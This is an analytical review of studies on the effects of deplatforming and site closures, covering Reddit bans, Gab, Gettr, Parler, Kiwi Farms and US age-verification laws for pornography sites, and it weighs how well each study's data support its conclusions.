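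Among the matched r/The_Donald users, the quarter who had posted most on Reddit cut their posting to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the quarter who had posted least roughly doubled theirs. The researchers take this as evidence that the move did not make a dedicated core more active. The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the heaviest posters would probably have become less active anyway, just as Twitter's super sharers would have shared less. People with only one to six posts also had little room to decline, especially since the comparison includes only people who posted at least once on both sites. The overall decline is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on dividing people by how much they had posted before.

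Most of the new sites' users had no match on Reddit. They may have changed their names or never posted there. The study also does not count members who went somewhere other than the official new site. Some from r/Incels moved to r/Braincels, an older subreddit on the same theme, and Russo and colleagues found that this let them carry on as before. Among former r/Incels members who also used incels.co, the share of their Reddit posts in similar forums rose from about 15 to 50 percent. Part of the 73 percent drop therefore came from members evading the ban by moving within Reddit, until Reddit banned r/Braincels too.

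### Fewer posts, but more toxic ones

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also measured the toxicity of posts with Google's Perspective tool, counting a post as toxic if it scored above 0.8 out of 1. They looked only at posts that mentioned one of the group's "objects of fixation", such as "leftist" or "democrat" for r/The_Donald and "women" or "feminism" for r/Incels. They found no significant change for r/Incels. For r/The_Donald, the toxic share rose by 0.9 percentage points when the community moved, or 42 percent of its earlier average.

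Among matched users with at least one toxic post on each site, the toxic share of posts rose by about 32 percent, so the overall rise in toxicity did not come only from milder members staying behind. Members of thedonald.win also used words like "we" and "us" about a third more often just after the move, which the researchers interpret as stronger identification with the group.

Multiplying the fall in volume by the rise in toxicity shows which was larger for r/The_Donald. Posts fell to 0.45 of their earlier level and the toxic share rose to 1.42 times its earlier level:

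0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64

Just after the move, posts fell to about 45% of their earlier level and toxicity rose by a factor of 1.42, so the community produced about a third fewer toxic posts. Toxicity would have had to rise by a factor of about 2.2 to cancel out the fall in posts. If the true fall in posts were at the small end of its confidence interval and the true rise in toxicity at the large end, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen, to about 88% of its earlier level.

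The toxic share covers only posts that mention one of the group's targets, and people used words for those targets less after the move. The frequency of those words fell by 44 percent at the cut-off but climbed back over the next four months. If the number of posts mentioning a target fell in the same proportion, toxic posts about those targets fell to about 36 percent of their earlier level (0.45 × 0.56 × 1.42). The study does not show what happened to abuse that used none of the listed words.

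The choice of period matters more, because the figure of 0.64 applies only to the days around the cut-off. Over the full 120 days, volume was about 0.90 of its earlier level, so a rise in toxicity of more than about 10 percent would increase the total number of toxic posts. The actual rise faded slowly and averaged roughly 25 percent, which made the total slightly higher than before. Whether the restrictions reduced toxic posting over the whole four months depends on how busy r/The_Donald would have been during the protests. A reduction still seems likely, because the protests set off a surge on the new site and would probably have done the same on the old forum.

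Posts on other sites would also shrink the gain. To cancel it at the cut-off, former members would have had to post more than half as much on sites like Gab, Parler and Telegram as on thedonald.win, and be just as toxic there. That is a lot for a community whose moderators were steering everyone to a single site, but nobody measured how much members posted elsewhere.

### Why people went to Voat, and why many came back

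Other banned communities went to Voat, which already had forums on many subjects. *User Migration in Online Social Networks* (Newell, Jurgens and colleagues, 2016) covers the summer of 2015, when two of Reddit's decisions angered its users. In June Reddit banned five forums, including r/fatpeoplehate. In July it dismissed Victoria Taylor, an employee whom volunteer moderators relied on, and 2,278 subreddits shut down temporarily in protest. So some of the people who tried Voat that summer were leaving because of how Reddit treated its moderators and had no interest in hate forums.

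The researchers linked accounts on Reddit and 21 alternatives by looking for rare usernames, since two people are unlikely to invent the same unusual name. At least 60 percent of the links were correct, judging by a blind test in which people compared what the accounts had posted. On Voat they found 16,367 linked users:

- 1,439 (9 percent) were migrants, who were more active on alternatives than on Reddit for at least two weeks.
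- 5,832 (36 percent) were "dual citizens", who kept using Voat for more than a week but did not consistently prefer it.
- 9,096 (56 percent) were "tourists", who had a burst of activity on Voat and never returned.

The volume of posts on Reddit hardly changed. Users who moved to Voat became 82 percent more active than they had been on Reddit, while those who moved to thedonald.win became less active. These results may differ partly because the studies defined migrants differently. Newell and colleagues defined them partly by high activity on the new site, which makes an increase more likely, while Horta Ribeiro's team counted anyone who posted at least once in both places.

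Newell and colleagues also coded 2,987 comments about leaving and collected 267 survey responses. Among 85 people who said they were using Reddit less in favour of Voat, 69 blamed Reddit's administrators and 65 blamed its moderation. Free speech was both a reason to leave Reddit and a reason to choose Voat. The most common reason people gave for preferring Reddit was its content on niche subjects, which smaller sites could not match. One user complained that many topics they followed were "unlikely to ever be ported over".

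People volunteered for the survey, so the percentages may not hold for everyone who left. The findings may still explain why a large site can ban a forum without losing many users. Someone who follows a dozen subreddits and loses one can return for the other eleven, but a person who mainly used the banned forum has much less reason to return, especially if Voat has a replacement.

### A hate forum and a conspiracy forum

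Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared two communities that moved to Voat: r/fatpeoplehate and r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon conspiracy forum that Reddit banned in September 2018. They counted everyone who posted in each forum in the six months before its ban, then estimated how many stayed on Reddit and how many joined Voat.

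| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate (70,739 people) | r/GreatAwakening (24,569 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit, did not join Voat | 65% | 17% |
| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | about 15% | about 41% |
| Left Reddit and joined Voat | 4% | 32% |
| Left Reddit, did not join Voat | about 16% | about 10% |

Monti and colleagues estimated that about 73 percent of the members of r/GreatAwakening, the QAnon forum, joined Voat, compared with 19 percent of r/fatpeoplehate's. They counted the new accounts in Voat's matching forums over six months, subtracted the usual number, and assumed that the rest came from the banned subreddit. The 73 percent is probably too high, because it is a share of the 24,569 people who had posted in r/GreatAwakening, which had over 71,000 subscribers. Someone who had only read the forum on Reddit and began posting on Voat would be counted as one of the 24,569,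 and so would a QAnon follower who came from Twitter.

The team then followed people who used the same username on both sites, 1,341 from r/GreatAwakening and 2,030 from r/fatpeoplehate. Most posted less on Voat than they had in the banned forums, but r/GreatAwakening members who had left Reddit altogether posted nearly as much as before. The average share of toxic comments rose from 21 to 30 percent for r/GreatAwakening and from 29 to 36 percent for r/fatpeoplehate, and remained higher for up to two years. The classifier counts vulgar language aimed at nobody as toxic, so not all of these comments are abusive.

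A rough version of the earlier calculation shows how much the type of community matters. If everyone who joined Voat had posted as much as before, toxic posting there would have been 104% of its earlier level for r/GreatAwakening (0.73 × 1.43) and 24% for r/fatpeoplehate (0.19 × 1.24). The real figures could be lower, since most people posted less, or higher, since the most active members were the most likely to move. Even so, the ban on r/fatpeoplehate probably removed most of the forum's toxic posts, while the ban on r/GreatAwakening may have removed few.

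Monti and colleagues also checked whether people reconnected with their old contacts on Voat. They linked two users if both had commented on the same post. For r/GreatAwakening, 16.7 percent of links reappeared, far more than when they shuffled people's comments at random. For r/fatpeoplehate, the figure was 9.4 percent, which chance could explain. They suggest that a shared conspiracy theory becomes part of people's identity, while mocking strangers is a more casual pastime.

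Another possible explanation is timing. Voat was tiny in 2015, but by 2018 it had many more users and several QAnon forums. More of r/fatpeoplehate's members might have moved if Reddit had banned the community three years later. The study covers only one community of each type, so it cannot separate the two explanations. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation decisions, includes records of several moves from Reddit to Voat, matched by username, so researchers can now repeat the comparison with more communities. That comparison would still leave out anyone who changed their username.

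### Talk about moving

Some researchers look for migration in what people write instead of matching accounts. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, published in September 2026, tested this method by comparing activity on Voat with talk about moving there in the 90 days before and after Reddit's bans. Posts and comments in Voat's version of r/fatpeoplehate rose from 180 to 46,750, but the share about moving between platforms fell from 3.8 to 0.6 percent because the new arrivals mostly talked about other things. A researcher who tracked only that share would have concluded that interest in migration was fading while the community was moving to Voat.

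For r/GreatAwakening, activity rose from 3,727 to 36,051, while talk of moving rose from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Voat's version of r/CringeAnarchy, a forum that Reddit closed in April 2019, became busier shortly before the ban. A simple before-and-after comparison would count some of that preparation as "before" activity and understate the move.

The share of posts about moving is also difficult to measure. The study's keyword search found only 13 percent of the relevant posts, and only a fifth of the posts it flagged were about moving. The percentages above therefore come from 609 posts that one person read and classified, and some of these percentages depend on a few ambiguous cases. The study does not match accounts across sites, so the rise in activity could include people who had never used the banned forums.

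### Voat's earlier users

Reddit's bans may also have affected people who used Voat for gaming, technology or funny posts. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* follows six Voat forums on such topics until the site closed in December 2020. Their average toxicity score doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018 and then levelled off. The average score in the matching Reddit forums stayed roughly stable.

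Few newcomers became central figures. In a typical month, only about 3 percent had as many connections as the top tenth of existing users. Newcomers mostly replied to one another, so separate conversations formed alongside the old ones. The two groups mixed more after the QAnon ban in 2018, but by then "existing users" included people who had arrived after the earlier bans, and the harsher tone had become normal. The paper suggests that a site in this position should act early, for example by limiting how much new accounts can post.

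They call their results descriptive because they could not tell which newcomers came from banned subreddits. Two details support their caution. Voat's technology forum scored about the same as Reddit's over the whole period, although Monti and colleagues found that former r/fatpeoplehate members joined forums of this kind. And in the forums for funny posts and videos, the clearest break in the toxicity trend came in February 2015, four months before Reddit's first large ban. Average toxicity could also have risen because Voat's loose moderation attracted ruder people regardless of the bans, or because politer users left.

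Many users seem to have left. The number of regularly active existing users in the six forums fell from about 800 in 2015 to about 200 in 2020. That category came to include earlier arrivals, so even fewer of the original users can have remained. The harm there was real but small in scale compared with that in the communities Reddit removed. The six forums had 1.4 million posts and comments in Voat's entire lifetime, about half as many as r/The_Donald had in four months.

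## Studies that follow banned accounts and the users of a closed platform

When Reddit bans a forum, its members keep their accounts but lose one meeting place. Twitter and Facebook more often ban a person, who then loses the account and its followers. Occasionally a hosting company takes a whole site offline, and all its users have to find another one at once.

### Banned users on Gab and Gettr

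Gab, which opened in 2016, attracted many people whom Twitter and Reddit had banned. In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues (2021) started with 29 million Gab posts by 322,397 people and looked for banned Twitter and Reddit accounts with the same names. Since strangers can choose the same name, they trained a classifier, about 95 percent accurate, to judge whether two accounts belonged to one person. This gave them 3,074 people from Twitter and 5,216 from Reddit. Three-quarters of the Reddit group had opened their Gab account after their last Reddit post, so the ban probably prompted many of them to join. Because the team started with Gab users, they could not measure what share of all banned users went there.

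The Twitter and Reddit groups both appeared to post more often per day on Gab than they had before. The increase for the Twitter group may be an artefact of missing tweets. Twitter did not let researchers keep the tweets of banned accounts, so the team recovered about 1 million tweets from public archives for 4,790 accounts, or roughly 210 each. The average account in their data had posted 51,443 times. If the team calculated daily activity from the archived tweets, they would have greatly underestimated how often these people posted on Twitter. The Reddit result is more reliable because the team could get every user's full posting history from an archive.

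People banned from Reddit also became more toxic on Gab. Among those banned from Twitter, about 60 percent became slightly less toxic and 20 percent became much more toxic. Ali and colleagues did not know why the platforms had banned these people. They also had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much of the change would have happened without a ban.

Tamar Mitts's *Banned* (2021) used a comparison group. It tracked 30,444 people with accounts on both Twitter and Gab and recorded Twitter's bans as they happened between September 2020 and February 2021. Twitter banned 2,200 of them. Only 745 of those banned, about a third, posted actively on Gab during the study, although all of them already had accounts there.

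Within 90 days of the ban, these 745 people's Gab posts scored about 17 percent higher on an index of hate speech. But the period included a presidential election and the attack on the Capitol, and people whom Twitter had not banned also became more hateful on Gab, which accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. The remaining 6 percent, the ban's estimated effect, is too small to distinguish from chance. After 30 days, the estimated effect is larger, at about 10 percent. Mitts also compared the banned users with people whose earlier Gab posts had been equally hateful, and estimated effects of 17 percent after 30 days and 11 percent after 90. A Twitter ban therefore probably made people somewhat more hateful on Gab, most clearly in the first weeks.

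Gettr, a copy of Twitter that opened in July 2021, offers a cleaner way to match accounts because verified users could link their Twitter account to their profile. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) draws on 15 million Gettr posts and 12 million tweets, and compares 454 verified users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who could still use both sites.

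| Group | Active on an average day | Median toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Banned from Twitter, posting on Gettr | 53% | 0.05 |
| Still on Twitter, posting on Gettr | 10% | 0.04 |
| The same people, posting on Twitter | 69% | 0.09 |
| Unverified Gettr users | 4% | 0.17 |

Banned users were about five times as active on Gettr as people who still had Twitter. Gettr was a sideline for the second group, so the gap doesn't show that being banned makes people post more. If the banned users had once been as active on Twitter as the people who remained there, they went from posting on 69 percent of days to 53 percent. Mekacher and colleagues could not check that assumption because the banned users' tweets were no longer available.

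In January 2022 Twitter banned Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman. The podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr in response, and many of his fans followed, but he criticised Gettr's policies and quit ten days later. Half of the unverified users who joined that month were inactive within 68 days, compared with 216 days for those who joined in July 2021. The banned users who joined in July did not leave any faster after Rogan quit. People who could go back to Twitter mostly did, much as most of Reddit's visitors to Voat had gone back to Reddit.

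The toxicity results from Gettr seem to conflict with those from Gab. People with accounts on both Twitter and Gettr were about twice as toxic on Twitter, and nobody's toxicity rose much the longer they used Gettr. Mekacher and colleagues think this is partly because these users had opponents to argue with on Twitter. Their tweets were most toxic when they mentioned accounts that they and similar users tended to quote with a comment instead of just reposting. These were often accounts of Democratic politicians, almost none of whom had joined Gettr. Gettr may therefore be a case of abuse moving to a site that few of its targets use.

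The Gab and Gettr findings can both be true. Most people who went from Twitter to Gab also became a little milder, and the median scores that Mekacher and colleagues report would not show a minority who became much worse. Verified users are often public figures or organisations, who may be more careful about what they write. The unverified users, who are more like Gab's ordinary members, scored more than three times as high. Ali's team compared people before and after a ban, while the Gettr comparison with Twitter covers only people whom Twitter never banned. Mekacher and colleagues suggest that the site people move to may matter more than the ban itself, but nobody has tested this by following similar people to both sites.

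A post with a low toxicity score can also be harmful, because the classifier would give a low score to a politely worded claim of election fraud. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, had lost his Twitter account but still streamed his podcast on Gettr. The podcast spread claims that Brazil's 2022 presidential election had been fraudulent, and Portuguese-language activity on Gettr rose in the weeks before rioters stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023.

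### How much of the audience follows

The users Ali and colleagues tracked from Twitter to Gab averaged 7,764 followers on Twitter and 167 on Gab, 98 percent fewer. If every follower saw every post, these users would have had to post about 46 times as often on Gab to get as many views. None of these studies finds an increase in posting or hatefulness nearly that large. The average is a crude measure, because a few very popular accounts can dominate it and the followers who do move may be unusually devoted. But the drop is so large that reach almost certainly shrank for most of these users.

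Organisations can lose even more of their audience. *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* (Buntain, Innes and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research on Britain First, a far-right group that had 1.8 million followers on Facebook before its ban and about 12,000 on Gab afterwards. It also cites a study of more than 10,000 channels that YouTube removed. Many of their owners opened similar accounts on BitChute, an alternative video site, but reached a much smaller audience there.

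*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) examines 165 bans of 101 influencers and finds that attention to them fell overall. It measures attention across the web instead of counting followers on one new site, because followers lost on one site might still find the banned person elsewhere.

Some far-right commentators, however, built audiences on BitChute similar to those they had on YouTube. A study of the English conspiracy theorist David Icke, whom several platforms banned in 2020, argued that the bans probably spread his material further. A person who is already famous can gain publicity from a ban, and supporters will look for someone they think a company has silenced.

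Reach also matters less for some kinds of harm than for others. In October 2018 Robert Bowers posted antisemitic messages on Gab just before he murdered eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. The number of people who saw his posts was a poor measure of how dangerous he was. A 98 percent fall in followers should far outweigh a 17 percent rise in hatefulness if the main concern is propaganda, but even a modest rise could matter more than the lost audience if the concern is that a few people will become violent.

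Platforms can also reduce the reach of content without removing anyone. In 2019 YouTube stopped recommending videos it considered potentially harmful but left them on the site. Buntain found in an earlier study that people then shared fewer of these videos on Twitter and Reddit as well. Since nobody lost an account, the people who made the videos had less reason to move. In comments quoted in TRAILS's *Study Sheds Light on How Deplatforming After the Jan. 6 Riot Impacted*, Buntain warned that this approach can look much like "shadow banning", in which a platform hides people's posts without telling them.

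### The weeks when Parler was offline

Like Twitter, Facebook and Amazon took action after the Capitol attack. Facebook removed more than 20,000 groups and pages, and Amazon stopped hosting Parler, which had about 2.3 million daily users and was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021. Buntain and colleagues measured activity on several sites. Public posts on Gab rose from about 58,000 a day in the month before the attack to 129,000 in the month after, then fell to 74,000 by April. Links to Gab became more common on Twitter and Reddit, and more people searched for it on Google.

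Hate speech on Gab also rose and stayed high for months. On Twitter, the share of posts containing hate-speech terms rose by more than half, from 6.9 percent, in the week of the attack, then fell most of the way back but never clearly below its December level. This is consistent with the *Nature* study's finding that followers of the banned accounts shared less misinformation, because those followers were a small part of Twitter and a change in their behaviour could easily disappear in a site-wide average.

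Buntain and colleagues describe these changes without claiming that the bans caused them. They could not separate newcomers to Gab from existing members, so Gab might have become more hateful because hateful people arrived or because existing members became more hateful. In a test of the classifier they used to measure hate speech on Gab, only 44 percent of the posts it flagged were hate speech, and it missed about half of the hateful posts. Mitts seems to have trained her classifiers on the same collection of about 124,000 labelled posts, so her results may be less precise than they look.

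Gab gained about 71,000 posts a day, roughly one for each of the 70,000 accounts that Twitter removed. People who post about politics on Twitter often write far more than one post a day, and some of Gab's new posts must have come from Parler's users, so Gab probably replaced only a small part of what the removed accounts had been posting. Some of the missing activity may have gone to Telegram, which gained users more slowly but kept attracting attention on Twitter for months.

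The account bans and Parler's closure came within days of each other, so site-wide totals cannot show which of them sent people to Gab. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* studies the closure on its own, using panels of 76,677 desktop users and 36,028 mobile users whom Nielsen pays to let it track their devices. The tracking records visits, so it includes people who read but never post, whom researchers cannot find by matching usernames.

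The team, led by Manoel Horta Ribeiro, compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other alt-tech platforms but spent little or no time on Parler. The table shows the estimated effect of the closure, in percentage points, on the chance that a Parler user visited each kind of site on a given day.

| | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
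| Parler | −7.4 | −17.6 |
| Other alt-tech platforms | +10.9 | +15.9 |

The net change across all alt-tech platforms, including Parler, was small and statistically insignificant, and visits to mainstream sites hardly changed. In the whole panel, a larger share of people visited an alt-tech platform while Parler was offline than before.

These results are the best evidence that closing a site can fail to reduce its users' activity, because the team followed individual people across ten other platforms. But a day counts as active whether someone visits for a few seconds or for three hours. Someone who visited both Parler and Rumble, an alternative video site, every day and then visited only Rumble would show no fall, even if their time on such sites halved. With only 344 Parler users, the team could also have missed a modest fall. The platforms tracked also include Telegram, which many people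 use as an ordinary messaging app, so some of the new visits may have had nothing to do with politics.

The study did not measure what people read or posted. If nobody stopped visiting such sites, the break-even multiplier is 1, so closing Parler would have increased net harm if its users found even slightly worse material elsewhere. Gab became more hateful over those weeks, but nobody knows whether Parler's former users were reading its most hateful posts.

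US Google searches for Parler fell from 100 in January to 8 in February and 1 in March, on a scale where the busiest month is 100. The site was back online by March. Its users had apparently left, but they were using similar sites.

### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members track, expose and harass people, including many transgender and disabled people. Some of its targets have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member falsely told police in London, Ontario that a Canadian transgender activist had committed murders, to send armed officers to her home. She then campaigned for Cloudflare to drop the forum. Cloudflare protected it from attacks that flood a site with junk traffic until it fails, and few controversial sites can stay online without such protection.

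Cloudflare stopped serving the forum on 3 September, and a Russian competitor that took over did the same two days later. By 18 September the whole forum was offline, including its dark web copy. It returned on 27 September. On 23 October Zayo, one of the world's largest internet carriers, blocked it, and it went offline again for a week.

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, had already been collecting all public posts from the forum and its main rival, Lolcow Farm. They added the forum's Telegram channels and estimates of web traffic. Cloudflare's decision first brought the forum publicity. Searches for Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold, and visits to its web addresses doubled for a day. Whenever one address failed, visitors tried another. During the long outages they talked on Telegram instead, and on some days in October and November the forum and its Telegram channels together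 had more messages than the forum alone did before the campaign. Most people went back to the forum as soon as it returned. Lolcow Farm gained no measurable activity.

By the end of December, the forum's posts, active users and traffic had each fallen by about half. Vu and colleagues also report that about 87 percent of casual members left, compared with half of the core members, who had written 80 percent of all posts. These two percentages probably overstate the campaign's effect. The core and casual groups add up to 57,589 people, exactly the number who had ever posted on the forum before September 2022. Someone who wrote two posts in 2015 and lost interest would therefore count as having left because of the campaign. The fall in daily active users is a better measure because it compares people posting just before the disruption with people posting after it.

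The remaining core members posted about 3 times a day, down from 3.5, so the forum shrank mainly because people left. It also gained 1,488 new members, whose posts were 2 to 2.5 times as toxic as usual for the first two weeks, then matched everyone else's.

If half of the activity stopped and the rest stayed on the forum, each remaining post would have to do twice as much harm for total harm to stay the same. Newcomers' posts were briefly that toxic, but newcomers made up only about one in seven of the people posting, and older members' toxicity rose only for a few days. By this measure, the campaign reduced harm in late 2022. But the forum's worst harm comes from members finding and harassing particular people, which a small group can do. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they could not tell whether the people targeted were any safer.

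The improvement was also temporary. The forum regained its earlier level of activity in 2023, although it then spent several months mostly on the dark web. Its owner controlled the data and could restore it on any working server. He also set up his own hosting company and protection against attacks. The campaigners wrote nearly 900 tweets on the busiest day in August, but fewer than 100 a day within a few weeks. Vu and colleagues conclude that a series of court orders against individual service providers would probably not work unless the authorities could also stop the people who run the site.

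### Why a ban and a closure can have different effects

When Twitter bans someone, their followers lose only one of the many accounts they read. Most have little reason to leave, so the banned person moves to Gab or Gettr almost alone. When a whole site closes, all its users need a new one at once, and they can move together if several similar sites are open. This would explain why a ban sharply reduces a person's reach, while Parler's closure mostly moved its users to other sites.

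The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the research on bans measured followers and attention, while the research on Parler measured the number of days on which people visited any such site. A popular Parler commentator may also have lost most of their followers in the move, but the panel could not show this. Someone who stopped following a banned influencer may have found another with the same views, which a count of attention to the first would miss. A fair test would follow the audiences of banned accounts and the users of a closed site in the same panel, and record how much time they spend with similar material on every site.

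Kiwi Farms fits the pattern only partly. About half of its activity disappeared for months, and its rival, Lolcow Farm, did not benefit, perhaps because Kiwi Farms had no close substitute. Someone who had spent years building threads about particular people could not take them to Lolcow Farm, where everyone posts anonymously and discussions centre on images. Parler's users needed only an account on another social network. If this explanation is right, the number of similar sites still open matters more than the closure itself.

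In *Safe havens for hate* (2025), a book on militant and hate organisations, Mitts extends this argument from sites to their rules. She argues that differences in moderation between platforms create "safe havens" where these groups can organise and recruit supporters. On this view, a stricter rule on one platform does little to stop an organisation as long as another platform tolerates it. In its review of the book, Kirkus Reviews adds that groups have often done their harm by the time a platform acts and they move to a more lenient one such as Telegram.

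Platforms could adopt similar rules, and Mitts devotes a chapter to whether this would work. The team that studied Parler suggests acting against several alt-tech platforms at once. But Gab advertises itself as a home of free speech, so it would lose its main attraction if it copied Facebook's rules. Hosting companies can try to force sites to change by dropping them, as they did with Parler and Kiwi Farms, but both sites found other ways to get back online.

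The book's findings may not apply to everyone who loses an account. A militant organisation has members who can open new channels and tell supporters where to go. Most banned users have no such help. In Mitts's own 2021 data, about two-thirds of the banned users did not actively use the Gab account they already had.

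## Age limits as natural experiments: pornography sites and social media

When a platform bans a community, it chooses whom to ban and when, and it usually acts because something has just happened. Twitter's removals after the attack on the Capitol, for example, came when the news had changed what everyone was posting, and they left no unaffected users for comparison. Laws that start on a fixed date in some places and not in others avoid much of this problem. Legislatures set the date months ahead, so it is unlikely to coincide with a sudden, unrelated change in residents' behavior. On that date, people in one state lose access to a website that people in the next state can still open, while a news story or a holiday affects both. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*, because the law sorts people into groups much as an experimenter would, though not at random.

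Louisiana was the first US state to require age checks on pornography sites, from 1 January 2023, and 24 other states have passed similar laws. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) explain in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* that the sites responded differently. Pornhub, the largest, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked everyone, including adults, in nearly all the other states. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, which a Czech company owns, ignored the laws. In most of these states, people therefore lost one large site but could still open its closest substitutes, much like Parler's users when Amazon stopped hosting it.

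### Building a comparison state

It is hard to find one state that resembles Louisiana closely enough to show what would have happened there without the law. A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of several states without the law, with weights chosen so that the average follows the affected state's path before the law as closely as possible. If *L* is Louisiana's figure in a given week and *S₁*, *S₂* and so on are the other states' figures, the method picks weights *w₁*, *w₂* and so on that minimise

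sum over the weeks before the law of (*L* − *w₁S₁* − *w₂S₂* − …)²

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The gap between Louisiana and the weighted average after the law starts is the law's estimated effect.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, applied the idea to Google Trends, which shows how often people in each state search for a term. An earlier version, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), lists the weights. For "pornhub" searches, the synthetic Louisiana is 31 percent Alabama, 16 percent Oklahoma, 15 percent Maryland, 15 percent Illinois and 13 percent Delaware, with small shares of five other states. The researchers matched it to the real Louisiana over the 52 weeks before the law. They then repeated the analysis for each of the other states as if it had passed the law on the same day, and calculated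 the gap between that state and its synthetic version. For Pornhub, XVideos and VPN searches, Louisiana's gap was the largest or second largest, which would be unlikely if the law had done nothing.

The team then wrote down its hypotheses and main method publicly before analysing the states that followed. This matters because a researcher who can choose among many reasonable comparison groups might pick the one with the most striking result. For the later analysis they used a related method that estimates trends shared by many states and predicts each affected state's path from them. These are the average changes over the three months after the laws took effect:

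| Search term | Change compared with prediction |
|---|---|
| "pornhub" | −51% |
| "xvideos" | +48.1% |
| "vpn" | +23.6% |
| "porn" | +4.3% |

Lang and colleagues also ran 800 variations of the analysis for each term, with different start dates, time windows and methods. Nearly all agreed on the direction of the change for the two sites, and 81 percent did for VPNs. The estimates in the opposite direction all came from variations that counted from the day a law passed instead of the day it took effect.

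Texas provides another check because a court put its law on hold. Searches for Pornhub there did not drop on the law's official start date. They dropped some months later, after the court decision was reversed and Pornhub left the state. If something else in autumn 2023 had caused the drop, searches should have fallen then.

### Why the percentages don't cancel out

A fall of 51 percent at one site and a rise of 48 percent at another are percentages of different amounts, so they don't show that migration was almost complete. Google Trends doesn't report those amounts, because it scores each term from 0 to 100 relative to its own busiest week. The table applies the same two percentages to three imaginary starting points.

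| Searches before the law | Searches after the law | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub 300, XVideos 100 | 147 + 148 = 295 | −26% |
| Pornhub 100, XVideos 100 | 49 + 148 = 197 | −1.5% |
| Pornhub 100, XVideos 300 | 49 + 444 = 493 | +23% |

The top row is closest to the truth because Pornhub had about three times as many searches as XVideos. Lang and colleagues therefore estimate the net reduction at about two-thirds of the fall at Pornhub. They caution that the two sites make up only about 40 percent of the market, so the calculation misses anyone who went elsewhere.

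The 23.6 percent rise in VPN searches can't be included in this sum, because someone may search for a VPN once and use it every day for a year, and many people want one for other reasons. VPNs also distort the figure for Pornhub. Google locates searchers by their internet address, so a Texan who looks for Pornhub through a server in New York isn't counted in the Texas figures. Some of the 51 percent fall therefore comes from people who kept using Pornhub through a VPN.

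*Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (Ford, 2025) extends the search data to September 2025. Ford is chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a policy institute. VPN searches jumped by about 47 percent in the week Pornhub blocked a state and stayed higher for about 20 weeks. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30 percent and remained about 25 percent higher. Ford interprets the later decline in VPN searches as a sign that people had found a way round the block. They might also have lost interest, and the search data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

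### Hours instead of searches

Brown and colleagues used a better measure, the time people spent on each site. The market research company Comscore gives a panel of about 550,000 US adults free software and similar rewards for letting it track their computers and phones. Comscore knows where each panel member lives, so it can place them in the right state even if they use a VPN. The researchers compared devices in each state where Pornhub shut down with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before the shutdown to eight weeks after. The two groups had followed similar trends before the shutdown.

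Time on Pornhub fell by 54 percent. The researchers attribute most of the remaining 46 percent to VPNs, since the block applied to every visitor with a local address. They then sorted the 25 largest adult sites by whether they had restricted access and calculated what happened to every 100 hours people used to spend on them.

| What happened after the restrictions | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that had never restricted access | 50 |
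| Stayed on restricted sites, probably through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The laws therefore reduced viewing by only about a tenth, mainly because half of it was on sites that ignored them. As much viewing moved as stopped, so the break-even multiplier is 2 if people watch the same content through a VPN as they did before.

No study has measured how harmful the shifted viewing was. Almost all of those hours went to XVideos and XNXX, and the researchers found no meaningful shift to the roughly 200,000 smaller adult sites. This is evidence against Pornhub's claim that its visitors went to "darker corners of the internet", at least for these adults. XVideos and XNXX could still be worse than Pornhub, which removed all videos from unverified uploaders in 2020.

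The panel doesn't record private browsing, so someone who switched to it after the law would appear to have stopped visiting adult sites. Brown and colleagues checked for this indirectly and found no rise in use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine people choose for privacy. Computers make up 87 percent of the panel's devices, while Pornhub reports that about 92 percent of its US visits come from phones. The split between stopping and moving elsewhere may be different on phones, but time on adult sites fell by 15 percent or less in every group the researchers examined.

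### Adults are not the target

The laws exist to protect children, but all of this evidence is about adults or people of unknown age. A 14-year-old who moves from Pornhub to XVideos is a case of displacement, while an adult who does the same has only migrated, because the law does not treat what adults watch as harmful.

Brown and colleagues found two conflicting clues about teenagers and call the evidence on minors inconclusive. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave like the younger group. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in homes without, and children probably do some of the viewing on a family computer.

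Ford nevertheless argues that the laws fail, using a formula that weighs minors against adults. A law passes the test if

(share of minors deterred × number of minors × harm per minor) ÷ (share of adults deterred × number of adults × benefit per adult) > 1

Ford estimates that there are about 25 adult viewers for every viewer aged 13 to 17. If viewing harms a minor as much as it benefits an adult, the law must deter minors at more than 25 times the rate it deters adults to do more good than harm. If the harm to a minor is five times as large, the rate must be more than five times as high. The calculation correctly shows that a law that closes a site to everyone can cause large losses for adults even when it works. But the result depends almost entirely on how harmful one thinks viewing is to a minor, which search data do not measure. It also assumes that deterred adults lose the whole benefit,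 when most could use XVideos instead.

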